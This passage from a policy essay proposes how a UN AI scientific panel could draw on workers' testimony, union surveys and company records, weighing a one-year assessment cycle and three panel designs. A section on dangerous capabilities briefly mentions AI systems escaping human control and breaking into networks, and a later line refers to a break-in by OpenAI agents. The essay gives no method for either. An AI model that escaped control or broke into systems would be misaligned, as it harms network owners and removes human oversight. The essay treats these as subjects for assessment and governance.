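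*Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) puts the traditional cycle for such panels at five to seven years and suggests that shorter, targeted evaluations could complement comprehensive reports. (Velasco works for the UN office that coordinates the Panel's secretariat.) The Panel could also fit the four phases into a year by running some of them continuously.

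| Phase | One-year version | Change from IPBES |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Anyone can suggest questions all year, and the authors choose among them in month 1 | Continuous |
| Synthesis | The call for evidence never closes, but this year's chapter uses what arrives by the end of month 5; authors draft in months 2 to 6 | Continuous call, shorter drafting |
| Review | Written comments and a dialogue workshop in months 7 and 8, then revision and published replies in months 9 and 10 | Kept, but shorter |
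| Return | Publication in month 11, then meetings in month 12 that also collect questions for the next report | Joined to the next framing phase |

Early discussion could prevent mistakes that are hard to correct later. The Joint Research Centre puts algorithmic scheduling among European workers at 24 per cent, while Eurofound's *A new world of work* puts it at 10 per cent. Eurofound counted people who said that a computer programme determined "to a large or some extent" when they had to work. The two surveys may have defined algorithmic scheduling differently. If software drafts a shop's rota and the manager approves it unread, a shop assistant might answer yes to one survey and no to the other. In a framing workshop, shift workers and managers could tell the panel's authors which arrangements are common and what to look for in the surveys.

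The Panel assesses existing research, so others would have to carry out any new studies. In *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers' Epistemic Authority in AI Research*, Miceli, Dinika and colleagues describe a project that shows what is possible within the year. Between 2023 and 2025 they hired 25 data workers in ten countries to investigate their own workplaces, and the workers produced 21 reports, films, comics and other works. The project's website, Data Workers' Inquiry, includes works on payment in gift cards and on a platform that shut thousands of African workers' accounts in March 2024.

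Each worker was meant to spend 50 to 70 hours on the project over two to three months, at €35 an hour. Paying 25 workers on those terms would cost about €44,000 to €61,000, before the cost of interviews, translation and legal advice. If the Panel announced its questions in month 12 of the previous cycle, a university or union could run a similar inquiry and submit the results by month 5. The African study took seven months and the Uber study two years, so the chapter could use studies like these only if they had started earlier.

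The Panel should allow time to protect contributors. Miceli and colleagues had local lawyers check each work before publication and offered the workers trauma therapy. Three content moderators in Germany had signed confidentiality agreements and feared retaliation, so they made a podcast under false names and with distorted voices. They recorded it in German because their accents in English might have identified them. A panel that published every submission under its author's name would hear little from such people. To include them, the Panel would need a trusted intermediary, perhaps a union or university, to confirm who they were without naming them.

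Trust is also slow to build. Miceli and colleagues recruited through relationships they had formed over years, which a team that started from nothing each January would not have. The Panel would need at least a few permanent staff to keep up contact between reports.

In the finished chapter, authors could apply IPBES's confidence labels to narrow claims. They might use "established but incomplete" for the claim that Uber's cut now varies widely between trips, since the evidence is strong but comes from one sample. The claim that dynamic pricing lowered drivers' pay would be "inconclusive". A driver at the dialogue workshop could object to either label and explain why.

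### A chapter on dangerous capabilities

A chapter on whether AI systems can break into computer networks, help someone make a weapon or escape human control would need a different balance of evidence. People outside the laboratory can still help set the questions. Hospital staff know which computer systems they cannot do without for a day, and a small bank's technicians know how long they take to install a security update. Such knowledge could lead the authors to study attacks on hospitals first, and could help them weigh frequent, moderate harms against a rare catastrophe.

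Testimony adds much less to measurement. A nurse can explain what an attack would do to her ward, but not whether a model could carry it out. That question requires controlled tests, and interviewing more nurses would not help answer it. The exception is testimony from insiders. A contractor who saw a company skip a safety test has evidence about how far to trust the published results, and may be bound by a confidentiality agreement as strict as a content moderator's.

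Companies hold much of the other evidence, including unreleased models, records of failed tests and logs of what AI agents did. Velasco and colleagues observe that earlier panels, which dealt mainly with academic and public science, never fully faced the problem of using private-sector expertise while managing conflicts of interest. The pesticide makers' part in the pollination assessment was a milder version of this problem, because independent scientists could buy the same chemicals and test them on bees, whereas nobody outside an AI company can test a model that the company keeps to itself.

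The multiple evidence base would also do the most harm here if the Panel borrowed it without limits. A company has its own experts, methods and standards, and could ask the Panel to accept its safety tests as valid on those terms. The method was meant to protect knowledge that powerful institutions had ignored, and using it this way would excuse such institutions from outside checks. The Panel could instead put the same written questions to every leading company, publish any refusals and look for independent evaluators who have repeated the most important tests.

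The four phases would then look quite different. Framing could be as open as in the chapter on work. Synthesis would need fewer workshops and more effort to obtain test results. Part of the review would have to be confidential, because a working description of a new attack could help criminals. In the return phase, hospitals and banks would need a plain account of what to prepare for.

### The case for pluralism and the case against

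The Uber study supports the argument that wider participation reveals harms experts would miss. The company's statement about its average cut was accurate, and a panel that relied on it could have concluded that nothing had changed. The study exists because drivers suspected a problem and handed over their records, which university researchers then analysed. A sceptic might say the Panel only has to read good social science. That is true in this case now that the study exists, but a panel that waits for publication may hear of the next such problem years late.

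Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, argues that collecting diverse opinions is not enough if the people consulted cannot challenge the categories that experts use. In one project, people from community organisations proposed 634 concepts for judging public spaces, which workshops reduced to six criteria, such as safety and comfort. The researchers then turned people's judgements into majority choices between pairs of images and used these to train an image generator. People preferred the new model's images to the old one's more often than not, but many comparisons had no clear winner, and a method based on choosing one image does not record why.

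An AI panel could make a similar mistake if it asked data workers to rate their jobs against its own definition of a good job. Mushkani largely accepts, however, that authors have to fix their categories at some point to compare countries such as Kenya and Germany. On this view, simplifying is legitimate if the authors explain their choice, keep a record of dissent and let the people affected ask for a revision.

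Legitimacy is a less reliable argument for pluralism. Workers may trust a report more if they had a part in it, but governments and companies have more power to act on it, and involving many people does not win over a government that has something to lose. Velasco and colleagues describe an international assessment of agricultural knowledge that more than 400 experts carried out from 2005 to 2008. It favoured ecological farming and criticised industrial agriculture, and the United States, Canada and Australia rejected it.

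There are two good replies. First, governments are not the only users of a report. The German moderators turned the complaints in their podcast into a letter, which one of the researchers read out at a European Parliament hearing, and a panel's findings could have supported their complaints. Second, a narrow panel isn't neutral either. In *Governing Emerging Technologies Globally*, Olugbade and McCarthy cite research that regards such panels as political no matter who sits on them.

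Opponents of pluralism have a strong case that it slows assessments down. A round of workshops would have delayed the Panel's brief on the OpenAI agents' break-in. Continuous consultation would partly solve this, because the Panel would already know whom to call. The Panel could also publish urgent briefs first and invite comments afterwards. That would be reasonable when a security flaw is still open, but risky for a chapter on work, where an early mistake about a group of workers could harm them.

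Capture is a more serious danger, because open participation favours companies, which can pay people to take part. Unions and campaigners have interests too. The African study's questionnaire was designed to serve the union's organising goals, and Miceli and colleagues describe their method as rooted in Marxism. One of their worker-researchers supported free-market policies and criticised socialism, which left the organisers unsure how far to accommodate such views.

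Closing the process would not remove these interests, because the members of a small panel also have employers, donors and friends. A better rule, which would have suited the pollination assessment, is that anyone may submit evidence but nobody may write a passage in which they have a direct stake. Authors should also judge comments by the evidence in them, so that a hundred identical letters count as one argument. Paying people who have no employer to support them would narrow the gap in resources.

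The last objection is that having many contributors will weaken a report's content. The passages on consent in IPBES's business assessment were weakened, but mainly because governments had to agree on the wording. The UN AI Panel's members can state a finding clearly and record who disagrees. They may still be tempted to add a sentence to please each contributor, and only firm editing can prevent that.

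### Three designs

The Panel could bring in other kinds of knowledge through its authors, a separate forum or its evidence. In the first design, called plural authorship, workers and Indigenous experts would write the report alongside scientists. Global Strategy Lab's *Design Options for Building an Effective Independent Panel on Evidence for Action* (2025), written for a proposed panel on drug-resistant infections, suggests letting organisations other than governments nominate up to a third of the experts, or up to 13 people on a panel of 40.

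Authors influence a report's conclusions more than anyone else. But 13 seats would be too few to represent the world's unions, Indigenous peoples, patients and consumers, and companies would want some of those seats too. A data worker on the Panel could also end up summarising journal articles, like the hypothetical herder. Global Strategy Lab warns that quotas may achieve little without travel money, training and pay for people's time, and the UN AI Panel's members are unpaid. Their terms run until 2029, so this design probably could not begin before then.

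A separate advisory forum would be quicker to set up and would leave the scientists in charge of the text. Its members could propose questions and comment on drafts. Companies and data workers should have separate forums, because the workers are unlikely to speak freely in front of their clients. The main risk is that the scientists ignore the members' advice.

*Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025) presents an index that scores AI developers on how far affected people can influence them. A developer gets credit for a consultation only if it publishes what people proposed and what it did in response. A general feedback address earns no credit, and neither does an advisory body without a charter, a list of members, regular meetings and published results. A forum attached to the UN AI Panel should have to meet the same requirements.

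In the third design, a small group of authors would write each chapter but draw on a much wider range of evidence, including union surveys, testimony, company records and laboratory tests. This is the fastest of the three designs and needs the least change to the Panel's rules. But contributors would have no control over how the authors interpret their evidence. The Panel could reduce this problem by letting contributors check any passage that relies on what they supplied, and by publishing any objections the authors reject.

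For now, the third design is the best choice for both chapters, with some help from forums. The chapter on work should have at least one author who has studied labour, and workers' forums should take part in both framing and review. The chapter on dangerous capabilities needs a wide forum, mainly for framing, and then authors who can press companies for evidence and judge it. If members of the workers' forums prove good at weighing evidence, governments could appoint some of them to the Panel in 2029.

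The Panel could try this in its next report, because it already has the power to form working groups and consult outsiders. It would have to invite submissions and publish a list of them with the authors' response to each. The association in Nairobi could then see whether its pay records had changed a finding and, if not, why.
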